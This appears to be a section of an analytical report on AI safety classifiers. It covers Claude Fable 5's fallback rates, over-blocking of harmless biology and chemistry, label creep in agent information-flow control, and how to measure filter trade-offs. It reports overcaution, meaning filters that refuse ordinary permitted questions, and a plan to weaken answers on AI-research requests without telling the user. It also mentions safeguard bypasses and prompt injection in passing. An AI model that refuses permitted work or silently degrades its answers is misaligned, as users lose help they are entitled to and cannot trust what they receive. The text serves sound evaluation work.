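At launch, Anthropic said the classifiers triggered a fallback in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Tech Jack Solutions' *Fable 5's Visible Fallback Is Live* objects that this average is of little use to people who ask the kind of questions that trigger a fallback. The rate for long tasks could also be very different from the average.

If a filter blocks 0.5% of harmless requests at random, it will interrupt about 1% of chats that have two requests and 63% of agent tasks that have 200. In 1,000 sessions made up of 950 such chats and 50 such tasks, it interrupts about 9 chats and 32 tasks, or 41 sessions in all. The operator can truthfully report a block rate of 0.5% per request or an interruption rate of 4% per session, even though people running agents have most of their tasks interrupted.

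These numbers also depend on how the software reacts to a block. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, explain that automated checks run on every request and that the refused content stays in the conversation history. Resending the same request therefore triggers another block. A program that retries five times adds five blocked requests to the count, although it has lost only one task. A program that follows their advice and stays on the fallback model for the rest of the conversation records one block, even if the weaker model does most of the work.

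When one agent in a multi-agent task hits a refusal, only that agent moves to the weaker model, so an evaluator who counts every affected task as lost overstates the damage. But developers have to request the fallback in every call, and forgetting it once can result in a refusal instead of a small loss of quality.

### Label creep

Information-flow control, an older technique from computer security, tracks where data came from, whereas the filters described so far judge the content of a request or an answer. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) applies the technique to agents, partly to stop malicious text in a web page or email from steering them. Each piece of data carries a label, such as the list of people allowed to read it, and anything derived from several sources inherits all their restrictions. For example, when an agent combines two documents, only people on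 both lists may see the result.

Restrictions therefore pile up as the agent works, and nothing in an ordinary run loosens them. Eventually the rules block most of what the agent tries to do. Researchers call this label creep. If each source is closed to a random 5% of staff, an agent that has used 20 sources can share its output with only 36% of staff, by the same formula as before. *APPA* (2026) proves, under the heading "Collapse", that such a label can tighten only a limited number of times and then stays as it is.

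A single restricted source can make most of an agent's calls restricted if it comes early. Suppose an agent with a lasting memory makes 20 tool calls in random order, and one of them returns restricted data. On average, just over half of the calls are restricted, counting the one that fetched the data. If four calls return restricted data, the average is 84%.

Dividing the work among several agents keeps some of them free of the restriction. Gregory, Domico and colleagues simulated this with thousands of artificial tasks and no language model in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026). They measured utility loss as the share of tool calls that introduced restricted data or ran under its label. These calls are at risk of being blocked, so the actual loss depends on the policy.

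The study compared different ways of connecting five agents against an ideal network, in which agents that needed each other's results could communicate directly. When 4 of 20 calls were sensitive, sending all messages through a central agent added about 5 percentage points of loss, and a ring added about 3, because intermediate agents picked up labels from data they only passed on. A network linking every pair of agents matched the ideal. Using more agents also reduced the loss, but the number of links to monitor in a fully connected network rises from 10 with five agents to 190 with 20.

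Giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents, such as one that handles all banking data, reduced the loss of utility in every network. But even the ideal network lost some, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that designers also need safe ways to remove labels.

Passing on only the labels of sources that influenced an output can reduce label creep, the spread of labels from inputs that did not affect the result. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) credits earlier work with this idea, and *Sightline* (2026) tests it on an agent built on the small model Qwen3-8B. Its method removed 50.0% of label creep but produced misses in 3.9% of episodes. If a job consisted of ten such episodes with independent misses, about a third of jobs would contain at least one. The errors that compound over many steps can therefore harm security instead of usefulness.

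The main agent can also have a sub-agent read the restricted data. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), the sub-agent returns a sealed result, which the main agent cannot inspect without taking on the restriction. The sub-agent can still use tools that its own label allows. The approach works well when the main agent only has to pass the result along, but not when its next decision depends on the result's contents.

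*APPA* instead lets operators register trusted conversions that assign data a new label, with a limit on how permissive each may be. If a conversion assigns too loose a label, a call can pass a check it should fail. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests replacing all-or-nothing labels with estimates of how much restricted information an output carries. It also discusses asking a person to approve exceptions, and cites work on planning tasks so they need fewer approvals.

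*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* uses a separate language model that compares the proposed output with the protected records and returns only "safe" or "blocked". This can release harmless output that a label alone would have stopped. But the checker also blocks some harmless output by mistake, so the chance of at least one wrongful block still grows with the number of approvals an agent needs in a task.

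## Claude Fable 5, a model released with almost all biology blocked

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it knew the model's filters would block many harmless requests, and accepted this to release the model sooner. Over the next six months, it changed the filters several times, tightening some and loosening others.

### The launch on 9 June 2026

Anthropic launched the same model as Mythos 5 for a small group of cybersecurity defenders and infrastructure providers and as Fable 5 for the general public. Fable 5 ran behind classifiers that looked for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers). When a classifier flagged a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user saw a notice.

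Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. It said it widened the filter because well-funded groups might seek help with dangerous research and because the models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, Mythos-class models predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a viral shell used to deliver gene therapies. They did better than specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. The same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic therefore made "most requests related to biology and chemistry" fall back to Opus 4.8.

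Anthropic said that Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5 in sessions without a fallback, which made up more than 95% of the total. The launch material emphasized the model's scientific abilities. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes how the company promoted it for drug discovery while rerouting questions about biological and chemical research. The drug-design results in the announcement came from Mythos 5, a version of the model that most drug researchers could not use.

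### How the safety margin works

Three weeks later, Anthropic explained its filters more fully in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which shows requests on a line from harmless to harmful. Clearly dangerous requests, such as one for a working chain of software exploits, are at the harmful end. Ambiguous requests come next, such as looking for security flaws, which both attackers and defenders do. The classifiers aim to block both kinds, plus a safety margin of probably harmless requests. Anthropic had used such margins before, but it made this one "much larger than in any prior launch".

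A margin helps because classifiers make mistakes. Suppose the classifier's score has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, and a request lies on the edge of the ambiguous zone. If the cut-off is at that edge, the request gets through half the time. Moving the cut-off 1 unit towards the harmless side reduces this to 16%, 2 units to 2.3%, and 3 units to 0.1%. The first unit of margin therefore prevents 34 misses per 100 such requests, the second about 14, and the third about 2. If harmless requests are spread evenly along the line, each unit blocks the same number of them, so a wide margin blocks far more harmless requests per miss prevented than a narrow one.

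The margin also limits the damage when someone gets around the filter. Many bypasses unlock only one narrow kind of behaviour, and with a wide margin that behaviour is likely to be harmless. Anthropic judged that the bypasses reported by 30 June were minor ones of this sort.

In August, Anthropic explained why it had blocked almost all biology at launch. It argued that harmful and beneficial biology can look alike. For example, making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. A skilled attacker can therefore present dangerous work as ordinary research. Anthropic considered the possible harm catastrophic and said that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months.

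### Under 5% of sessions, but most of some subjects

The classifiers can block nearly a whole subject even when the overall interruption rate is low. The rate is 4% if 4% of sessions involve a filtered subject and the classifiers interrupt all of them, or if 8% involve one and the classifiers interrupt half. The rate can also fall without any improvement in the filter if biologists stop using the model.

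Outside testers found much higher rates in the affected subjects. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI reported that the model refused nearly 100% of questions on biology and cybersecurity. Vals AI scored the model both with and without credit for Opus 4.8's answers:

| Test | With fallback | Refusals counted as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Vals Index (economically useful tasks) | 75.14% | 74.92% |
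| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.18% | 55.56% |

On GPQA Diamond, Fable 5 ranked second when Opus 4.8's answers to the questions it refused were counted, and 94th when they were not. The gap between the two scores comes from refused questions that Opus 4.8 answered correctly, so the filters must have blocked at least 38% of the test, which covers physics as well as biology and chemistry.

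People with exam-style science questions lost little when the fallback model, Opus 4.8, answered them, since the combined system still came second. Anthropic's own apps switched to Opus 4.8 automatically. For developers who had not set up the fallback, the system answered 55.56% of GPQA Diamond questions correctly.

Another tester, Artificial Analysis, found that about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index fell back to Opus 4.8, most of them science questions. It included the Opus 4.8 answers in the score, and the combined system ranked first with 64.9 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, Fable 5 refused 9% of questions but still scored 53%, the highest result up to then. A biologist could not have learned from either ranking that Fable 5 blocked almost all biology.

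### The probe with 120 exam questions

An independent test in June used much easier questions. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* took the first 15 questions in each of eight subjects from MMLU, a standard collection of multiple-choice exam questions. A script sent each one separately through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, with an instruction to reply with only the letter of the answer. Fable 5's filters blocked 43 of the 120 questions, or 36%. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 in the same setup, so the blocks came from Fable 5's filters.

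| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

The blocked questions included one about natural selection in giraffes, one about how many phases a three-component mixture can have at equilibrium, and one about how long muscles take to restore an energy store after intense exercise.

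Each subject had only 15 questions. If these are treated as a random sample, the results are consistent with a true block rate as low as 78% for high-school biology and anywhere from 45% to 92% for virology. If the two subjects had the same true rate, a gap this large would appear by chance about one time in ten. The evidence for the study's most striking claim, that the filter blocked introductory biology more often than virology, is therefore weak. The overall rate of 36% also depends on the choice of subjects, and would have been higher with fewer questions on mathematics and philosophy.

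The difference between groups of subjects is much better supported. The filters blocked 32 of 45 questions in high-school biology, college chemistry and college medicine, and none of 45 in mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. The probe measured a single configuration at one time, and its author warns that Anthropic can retune the classifiers without changing the model, which the company did in the August revision.

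The probe found no blocked questions in computer security, which seems to conflict with Vals AI's finding of near-total refusal in cybersecurity. But the probe asked only for facts, and its author suggests that the cyber filter may respond to code and operational tasks instead. If so, an exam-style test would greatly underestimate the loss for people who do security work.

### Complaints about visible and hidden limits

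Many early complaints were about a safeguard that users could not see. Fortune (2026) describes the reaction to a paragraph in the 319-page system card, the document in which Anthropic reports its safety tests. Anthropic wrote that it would deliberately weaken Fable 5's answers to some requests about building advanced AI models, without telling the user, through methods that included activation steering.

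In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert, who builds open AI models, called the visible biology and cyber filters "quite sensitive" and frustrating, but thought Anthropic was entitled to use them and was being consistent. He objected to the hidden limits because users who get a worse answer without being notified cannot tell that anything is wrong. He asked why Anthropic had not used a visible classifier for AI research as well.

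On 11 June, two days after the launch, Anthropic agreed to make the filter visible. In *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, its developer account, ClaudeDevs, apologised and warned that the change would block more harmless requests for a time. People can test a visible filter and learn where its boundary lies, so Anthropic expected to need a stricter one for the same protection. Lambert welcomed the change but wrote that it did not fully restore trust.

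The filters also made the model hard to evaluate. According to the article on Claude's benchmark results, scores measured without the filters apply to a model the public cannot use, and scores measured with them go out of date whenever Anthropic retunes the filters. To find out which model had answered a question in Claude Code, testers had to search its event logs, because the answer text did not record the switch between models.

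### The stricter cyber classifier of 30 June

On 12 June, the US government placed export controls on both models after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's cyber safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality quickly enough, so it suspended the models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a stricter cyber classifier.

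Anthropic said that the new classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The company did not say how much more often. Mercor retested the model after the re-release and found it much worse at diagnosing software faults, which gives some idea of how much usefulness was lost, though only for one kind of work.

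According to Anthropic, the stricter filter prevented little harm directly. Much weaker models, including Opus 4.8, could find the same software flaws, so the bypass had exposed only routine defensive work inside the safety margin. But the stricter filter was part of how Anthropic resolved its dispute with the government, and users had been getting no use out of the model because they couldn't access it. How strictly an operator sets a filter may therefore depend on what a regulator will accept, even if the operator thinks a looser filter would be safe enough.

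### The biology revision of August

Anthropic announced new biology safeguards on 7 August. It had rewritten the classifier's constitution, the rules for which content to block and which to allow, to describe harmless uses in detail. After asking experts inside and outside the company for comments, it generated new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the new version reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across the company's products.

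The revision was meant to help people interpret lab results, understand symptoms or study biology, and to give clinicians more support. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a fallback model, which was now Claude Opus 5, a newer model than the fallback used at launch. Anthropic said Fable 5 was still not usable for professional biology research or drug development.

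According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the update reached Claude's apps and Anthropic's own developer platform on 6 August and was to reach Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud services later. When a request was still blocked, app users got an answer from Opus 5, while developers without a fallback got no answer.

The 85% figure gives a rough idea of the original safety margin's size. Of every 100 biology requests that fell back before the update, about 85 no longer did. If the new classifier still caught everything harmful or ambiguous that the old one caught, all 85 came from the margin. At launch, the margin would then have held at least five times as many requests as Anthropic actually wanted to block.

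However, Anthropic later described the figure more narrowly, when *Made with Fable 5.1* said in September that the filters fired 85% less often on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. That version leaves out professional research, so it cannot show how much of the total blocking was unnecessary. A student and a drug designer could therefore have had very different experiences of the same update.

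Most of this improvement would not have been visible in the overall fallback rate. If, for example, 4% of sessions had triggered a fallback before August, 3% because of biology and 1% for other reasons, removing 85% of the biology fallbacks would lower the total to about 1.5%. An ordinary user would hardly notice a drop of 2.5 percentage points, but someone whose health questions had nearly always triggered the fallback would now see it about one time in seven.

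### Fable 5.1 and access for verified researchers

Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, brought a similar change in cybersecurity. Anthropic said that Claude Code users could expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the cyber filters. Part of the reduction came from a policy change that let the model look for software vulnerabilities, though not develop ways to exploit them. Penetration testing, in which a security team attacks a system with its owner's permission, still went to an Opus model.

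Anthropic measured the 60% improvement against Fable 5's previous safeguards, which by then included the stricter classifier of 30 June, so some of the improvement may have just reversed that tightening. The Fable 5.1 system card says false positives were also lower than at Fable 5's launch, but its summary doesn't say by how much. The card adds that Anthropic deliberately kept a wider safety margin because the new model had stronger cyber abilities, and that Fable 5.1's filters were still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5.

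Professional researchers needed a different solution, because their legitimate requests are often the ones Anthropic considers dangerous. In June, Anthropic promised some biomedical researchers access within weeks. By September, it had enrolled the first participants in its Life Sciences Verification Program, which it developed with the US government. The programme gives verified life scientists access to Mythos 5.1 with biology safeguards designed for professional research, and leaves the other safeguards in place. Only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1 at the time. A separate Cyber Verification Program offered security teams reduced safeguards on some other models, and Anthropic planned to add Mythos-class access.

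Verification can distinguish a drug company's researcher from an attacker by checking the person's identity and workplace, information that a content filter lacks. Their requests to design a protein may read the same, so moving the filter's cut-off cannot separate them. Legitimate researchers who do not qualify or are still waiting for approval remain blocked.

### Where Fable 5.2 stands

Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, still has biology restrictions. Anthropic says a large fraction of dual-use biology requests, those with both helpful and harmful applications, may fall back to Opus 5. The company does not recommend any Fable model for professional biology research or drug development. Offensive cybersecurity requests are also likely to fall back often, in their case to Opus 4.8.

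The filters examine everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories, so text that someone else wrote can trigger a fallback. After a fallback, the conversation stays on the Opus model until the user changes it back.

Life scientists can now apply for Mythos 5.2 through the verification programme, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The gap between this restricted model and the public version, Fable 5.2, is small on some tests. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of scientific computing tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. For a protein-design test, the same comparison lists 85.1% for Mythos 5.2 but no result for Fable 5.2, so it does not show how much a protein designer loses by using the public version.

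Anthropic charges for biology requests that its filters block before the model produces any output, but not for cybersecurity requests blocked at that stage. It says this is because charging disrupts coordinated attacks and because biology was among the categories with the lowest false positive rates as of September. This is a large change from June, when the filter blocked almost all biology.

The claim depends on what counts as a false positive. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 applies the term to uses that the classifier "is not intended to block". If the policy covers drug design, blocking an honest drug designer is not a false positive by this definition. A rate that counted every blocked harmless request could be much higher, particularly among professional biologists.

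### Whether the cut-off or the scope caused the loss

Two choices by an operator can make a filter block harmless biology. The operator can set the cut-off so low that the filter blocks requests with only slightly suspicious scores. Or the operator can define the blocked subject so broadly that it includes harmless questions, which the filter then blocks correctly under its rules. The user sees the same block in both cases.

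Most of the evidence suggests that the problem was the classifier's scope rather than its cut-off. Anthropic said it had launched with a very broad biology classifier, and the probe's results fit that. A filter for biology in general could easily block a question about giraffes while allowing four questions about viruses, which would be an unlikely result for a filter that ranked requests by danger. Anthropic also fixed much of the problem by rewriting the rules and retraining the classifier, which would have been unnecessary if a looser cut-off had been enough. Part of the later improvement in cybersecurity likewise came from permitting a kind of work that the earlier policy had blocked.

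Where Anthropic set the cut-off may also have contributed. Its diagrams show a single movable boundary on a line from harmless to harmful, and the company said it had tuned the safeguards conservatively. In the probe, the filters blocked only some of the chemistry and medicine questions. A slightly looser setting could have let through requests near the boundary.

Anthropic has not published the classifier's scores for the blocked questions, which would help show whether the cut-off or the rules caused the blocking. If the giraffe question scored 0.99, no reasonable cut-off would have let it through, and Anthropic had to change the rules. If it scored 0.30 against a cut-off of 0.25, a small adjustment to the cut-off would have been enough. On the available evidence, the loss in biology resembles the one in the Kaiser study of library filters, where the strictest level blocked far more health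 pages largely because it added whole categories.

### What a trade-off curve would reveal

Anthropic's diagrams of the safety margin have no numerical scale, and its percentages describe changes in how often the filters fire. Neither shows how much harm the filters stopped at each setting. For cybersecurity, Anthropic reported that Fable 5 complied with none of the harmful single requests in one outside test, but it did not give the false positive rate for the same setting, which is also needed to plot a point on the trade-off curve.

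Without a curve, nobody outside the company can tell whether a narrower margin at launch would have stopped the same harmful requests. Fable 5 started with the broad filter, so the public never saw its usefulness fall as Anthropic tightened the setting. The size of the original loss is therefore no evidence of a sudden drop. Usefulness could have dropped all at once, fallen steeply over part of the range, or declined gradually between a narrow weapons filter and a block on nearly all biology.

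The 85% drop in fallbacks with the August update also has two possible explanations. If detection stayed the same, the new classifier had a better trade-off curve. If detection fell, some of the gain came from accepting more risk. Anthropic said it had verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research, but gave no rate. In the bell-curve model, a few points of detection can make a very large difference to utility, so without that rate, most of the trade-off is unknown.

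## Measuring the trade-off before release

An operator can draw a trade-off curve for its own filter before release, although outsiders cannot draw one for Fable 5's filters. The operator needs the filter's scores on suitable test items, and collecting those items is most of the work. A curve measured on the wrong requests can look acceptable even though the filter makes the system useless for some users.

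### Collecting items by subject

The operator needs harmful items to measure the detection rate and harmless ones to measure the false positive rate. It should sort both by subject, because blocks tend to cluster, as they did when Fable 5 blocked nearly all biology. Each subject also needs questions at several levels of difficulty, because a low false positive rate on easy questions can hide a high one on harder questions. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of an Anthropic chemical weapons filter on harmless chemistry questions from two exam collections. The filter blocked 1.50% of the questions from MMLU and 26.05% of the much harder ones from GPQA.

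People should also check a sample of any automatic labels. Cognetti and Krishnamachari automatically counted some answers as help with harmful prompts, but one of the researchers reread 40 of these answers and found that six were safe.

### How many items each subject needs

Suppose a filter blocks none of n harmless items. If its true false positive rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

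(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A clean result on 300 items therefore shows a rate below about 1%, and showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 items. Drug-safety researchers use the same rule for side effects that nobody in a trial experienced, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also works for subgroups. Each subgroup needs its own sample, so an operator with 20 subject areas needs about 60,000 harmless items to show a rate below 0.1% in each.

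If the filter blocks some of the items, the sample has to be larger:

| Harmless items blocked | Items needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10,500 |
| 12 | 19,400 |

A good filter can easily fail the smallest test, which requires it to block none of 3,000 items. If its true block rate is 0.05%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of passing. That chance rises to 79% in a test that uses 20,000 items and allows up to 12 blocks.

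Testing more subjects makes it more likely that at least one will produce a clean result by chance. If the true rate is exactly 0.1% in all 20 subjects, each has a 5% chance of a clean result on 3,000 items, and the chance that at least one gets a clean result is 64%. Using 6,000 items per subject reduces that 64% to about 5%.

These calculations assume that the items are independent. A set of 3,000 rewordings of 100 questions gives little more information than the 100 questions alone, because a filter that blocks one version will probably block the others. Harmful items also need to be independent. Showing that a filter misses fewer than 1% of them takes about 300 independent examples with no misses.

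### From the histogram to the curve

The operator runs every item through the filter once and saves the scores. Cognetti and Krishnamachari did this with 970 prompts and also saved the language model's answers and the filter's scores for those answers. They could then calculate the effect of any combination of cut-offs without running the models again.

A histogram of the harmless scores shows where tightening will reduce utility most. If f(t) is the height of the histogram at score t, scaled so that its total area is 1, then lowering the cut-off from t by a small amount Δ reduces utility by about f(t) × Δ. Utility falls steeply as the cut-off moves through a group of tall bars, and drops all at once when it passes a spike at a single score. In the toy service with the automated message, 600 of the 1,000 harmless requests would appear as a spike at 0.40, and the operator would see it before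 trying any cut-off nearby. Guard models often give scores very close to 0 or 1, so their histograms are easier to read with log-odds on the horizontal axis.

The operator then sweeps the cut-off through every distinct score and calculates the detection rate and utility at each one. For a factuality filter, the results should include the non-empty rate, because an empty answer contains no false claims. The whole curve is worth keeping because different measures favour different cut-offs. In Cognetti and Krishnamachari's sweep, which used two versions of the F1 score, the best cut-off was 0.60 for classifying prompts and 0.74 for the complete system's decisions.

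A cut-off chosen on one set of items needs testing on another. Cognetti and Krishnamachari also tried a filter that rechecked the model's answers to borderline prompts. It did slightly better than a single tuned cut-off on the data used for tuning, but not consistently better on held-out data.

### Adding test points where utility falls fastest

A sweep takes little work when the setting is a cut-off on saved scores. Other settings, such as the share of refusals in a model's training data or the rules that an AI agent must follow, need a new experiment for each value. The operator can then test only a few values and should choose the most informative ones.

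*Guardrails as Infrastructure* (2026) tested five increasingly strict sets of rules for agents that use tools, with 45 runs for each set:

| Rules | Tasks completed | Safety score (0 to 1) | False block rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the three loosest sets | 35.6% | 0 | 0% |
| Fourth set | 13.3% | 0.597 | 6.7% |
| Strictest set | 6.7% | 0.681 | 6.7% |

More tests among the three loosest rule sets would probably add little. The next test should fall between the third and fourth sets, where the share of completed tasks fell by 22 percentage points. Safety began to improve only once the rules included constraints and budgets, so an operator could test constraints without budgets. The operator should measure completed tasks as well as blocks, because the false block rate rose by only 6.7 points over the same step.

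If the dial is numerical, the operator can repeatedly test the midpoint of the interval where utility falls most. In the toy service, utility is 94% at a cut-off of 0.5 and 30% at 0.3, so the next test is at 0.4. If the scores of the 600 requests are spread evenly from 0.30 to 0.48, utility at 0.4 is 63%, which splits the fall into two similar parts. If the requests are copies of one message that scores exactly 0.40, utility at 0.4 is still 90%, because the filter blocks only scores above the cut-off. A test at 0.35 then gives 30%. If the same 60-point fall remains as the interval keeps halving, it is a sign of a jump. Five halvings narrow the interval to 1/32 of its original width.

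### Two cut-offs under three limits

The work Sharma and colleagues published in January 2025 remains one of the best-documented examples of setting cut-offs by a sweep. Their system has one classifier that scores the user's input and another that scores the model's answer as the model writes it, stopping the answer if the score passes a cut-off. Anthropic trained both on examples generated from a constitution, as it later did for Fable 5's biology filter.

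The researchers tried many pairs of cut-offs on a set of attempts to get past the safeguards. They measured false positives on OR-Bench and on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. They chose the pair with the highest detection rate that met three limits:

- On WildChat conversations with several turns, false positives could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points over the unguarded model.
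- On WildChat conversations with a single turn, the false positive rate could be at most 5%.
- On OR-Bench, false positives could rise by at most 5 percentage points over the unguarded model.

The operator has to choose the two cut-offs together because they share one allowance for false positives. Loosening the input filter leaves room for a stricter output filter, and vice versa. An operator who fixes one cut-off before looking at the other may miss the best pair. Trying 100 values for each gives 10,000 pairs, which is a small calculation once the scores are saved.

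With the chosen pair of classifiers, the system refused over 95% of the attempts in a held-out set, compared with 14% without them. Sharma and colleagues then tested it on 5,000 random conversations from Anthropic's Claude.ai service. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Given the sample size, the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 0.2 to 0.6 points.

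An earlier prototype, which screened for a wider range of weapons, refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. Later classifiers for the same purpose used an improved method, including a longer list of permitted content and new cut-offs, and refused about 1.74%. They also stopped more of the attacks in a sample collected against the prototype, although those attacks weren't designed to beat the new classifiers. The improvement therefore came largely from a better trade-off curve, not just from looser cut-offs.

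### The worst subject beside the average

The loss in chemistry was larger than the 0.38-point average on Claude.ai. In 1,000 WildChat conversations about chemistry, the model itself refused 3.6%, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, about nine times the average increase. If chemistry made up 1% of all conversations, these extra blocks would add only 0.03 points to the average, so a limit on the average gives chemists almost no protection. The operator should report the rate for the worst-affected subject next to the average.

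The worst result in a large set of subjects is partly bad luck. If a filter blocks 2% of harmless items in each of 20 subjects, and the operator tests 100 items in each, the worst subject will typically show a block rate of about 5%. Retesting that subject on new items shows whether the filter really treats it differently.

### Running the filter on live traffic without blocking

Even a large test set may differ from what users send. In a shadow deployment, the new filter scores live traffic and records what it would have blocked, without affecting users. The operator can keep the old filter running during the test.

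Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested Anthropic's successor system this way on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. A cheap first stage, called a linear probe, checked every exchange using activations that the model had already computed. It sent about 5.5% of traffic to a second stage, a separate language model trained as a classifier. The final score for those exchanges was a weighted combination of both:

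final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The system marked 0.05% of traffic for refusal, so more than 99% of the exchanges that reached the second stage passed. A false alarm in the first stage only adds some computation, so that stage's cut-off can be much stricter than the final one.

The new system's refusal rate is well below the 0.38% measured a year earlier, but the two-stage design does not explain most of the difference. Cunningham and colleagues' version of the older design, with separate input and output classifiers, refused only 0.073% of live traffic. The rules, models and cut-offs had also changed since the first study.

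Their results also show how far refusal rates on live traffic can differ from those on a test set. They set the cut-offs of two earlier filters so that each refused 0.1% of WildChat. On live traffic, one refused 0.073% and the other 0.038%, a nearly twofold difference.

Hospitals call the same method a silent trial. In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) tested a model that uses ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys to predict which ones will need surgery. With its cut-off set to catch 90% of those cases, the model wrongly flagged 31% of the kidneys that did not need surgery in the original test images. They then ran it on new patients without showing its predictions to the doctors, and it flagged all 523 kidneys, including the 387 that did not need surgery.

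Most of the drop in performance came from a change in image format from JPEG to PNG, though the patients were also younger than before. Saving the new images as JPEGs reduced the false positive rate from 100% to 74%. Retraining the model with data from the trial lowered it to 48% in another group of patients. The retrained model caught 99% of the cases that needed surgery, above the 90% target, so a looser cut-off could probably have reduced false positives further.

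A more recent example is a program that checks an AI agent's output for signs of fabricated text, described in *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026). Before deployment, it raised no false alarms on four harmless cases, a result compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 50%. On its first day in shadow mode, it flagged a star-rating field shared by about ten sources as suspicious repetition. The error would have recurred daily, but the developers fixed it that same day, and the program raised no alarms over the following 26 days of the planned trial.

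A shadow deployment measures how often a filter would block requests, but not how many of those blocks would be mistakes. The 0.05% in Anthropic's trial includes any harmful requests that the system caught. People can review the flagged items, since 0.05% of a million exchanges is only 500, but finding rare harmful requests among the items that passed is much harder. In shadow mode, an agent continues its task after a request that the filter would have blocked, so the operator should count tasks with at least one such request as well as the requests themselves.

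### Telling a real drop from one made by the measure

A steep fall on the finished graph may come from the way the operator scored the results. The debate over sudden gains in language models offers several ways to check. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, blamed all-or-nothing scores, which compound small errors in the same way as blocks in a long agent task. The same happens when a stricter filter removes parts of an answer. If an answer has ten parts and each survives independently of the others:

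| Parts that survive | Answers that survive whole |
|---|---|
| 98% | 82% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 60% | 0.6% |

Between the first and third rows, utility falls by 18 points if the operator counts parts and by 71 points if it counts whole answers. In the last row, a test of only 100 answers would probably contain no intact ones, and the operator might conclude that nothing useful was left. The smallest nonzero success rate a test can show is one divided by the number of items.

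The operator should therefore rescore the saved outputs with partial credit and test more items. If the steep fall disappears, the all-or-nothing score created it. In one set of tests, Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92% of the sudden gains earlier researchers had identified by hand appeared under two measures, one that required an exact match with the correct answer and one that gave full or no credit for a multiple-choice question.

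Some of the sudden gains remained even under continuous measures, which give partial credit. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that these gains began once a model's training loss fell below a certain point.

Random variation between training runs can also make a gradual change look sudden. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, reset the final layers of a small language model and retrained it 80 times from different random starting points. When exam questions made up 10% of the training data, one group of models scored near 0% on the exam, mostly because their answers were in the wrong format, and the other scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. The split remained when performance was measured on a continuous scale. More runs succeeded as the share of exam questions increased,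 but someone who trained only one model at each share could have seen an abrupt jump.

When a developer trains models with different shares of refusals, the results could also vary between runs, since two runs of one recipe for Arabic safety training produced very different Llama models. For settings that require retraining, the operator should repeat the training several times at each setting and plot every result. Moving the cut-off of a finished classifier does not require repeated runs, because the saved scores stay the same.

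### What the tests miss

The measured curve applies only to the traffic the operator tested. A month-long trial in December may miss requests that are common during school terms. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* reports that a system for finding side effects of cancer treatment in medical notes performed worse in a three-month silent trial than in tests on older notes. The researchers attribute this to changes in how staff wrote notes and in the mix of cases.

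A shadow deployment also cannot show how users respond to being blocked. tianpan.co's *Your Guardrail Is a Model Too* (2026), a practitioner's blog post, argues that blocked users rarely complain and instead rephrase, retry or leave. Suppose 500 of 10,000 daily requests come from chemists, and a filter blocks 20% of their requests and 0.1% of everyone else's. The overall block rate is 1.1%. If four-fifths of the chemists give up, the overall rate falls to 0.3%, although the filter has not changed. The operator can look for such departures by tracking how many people in each field return after a block.

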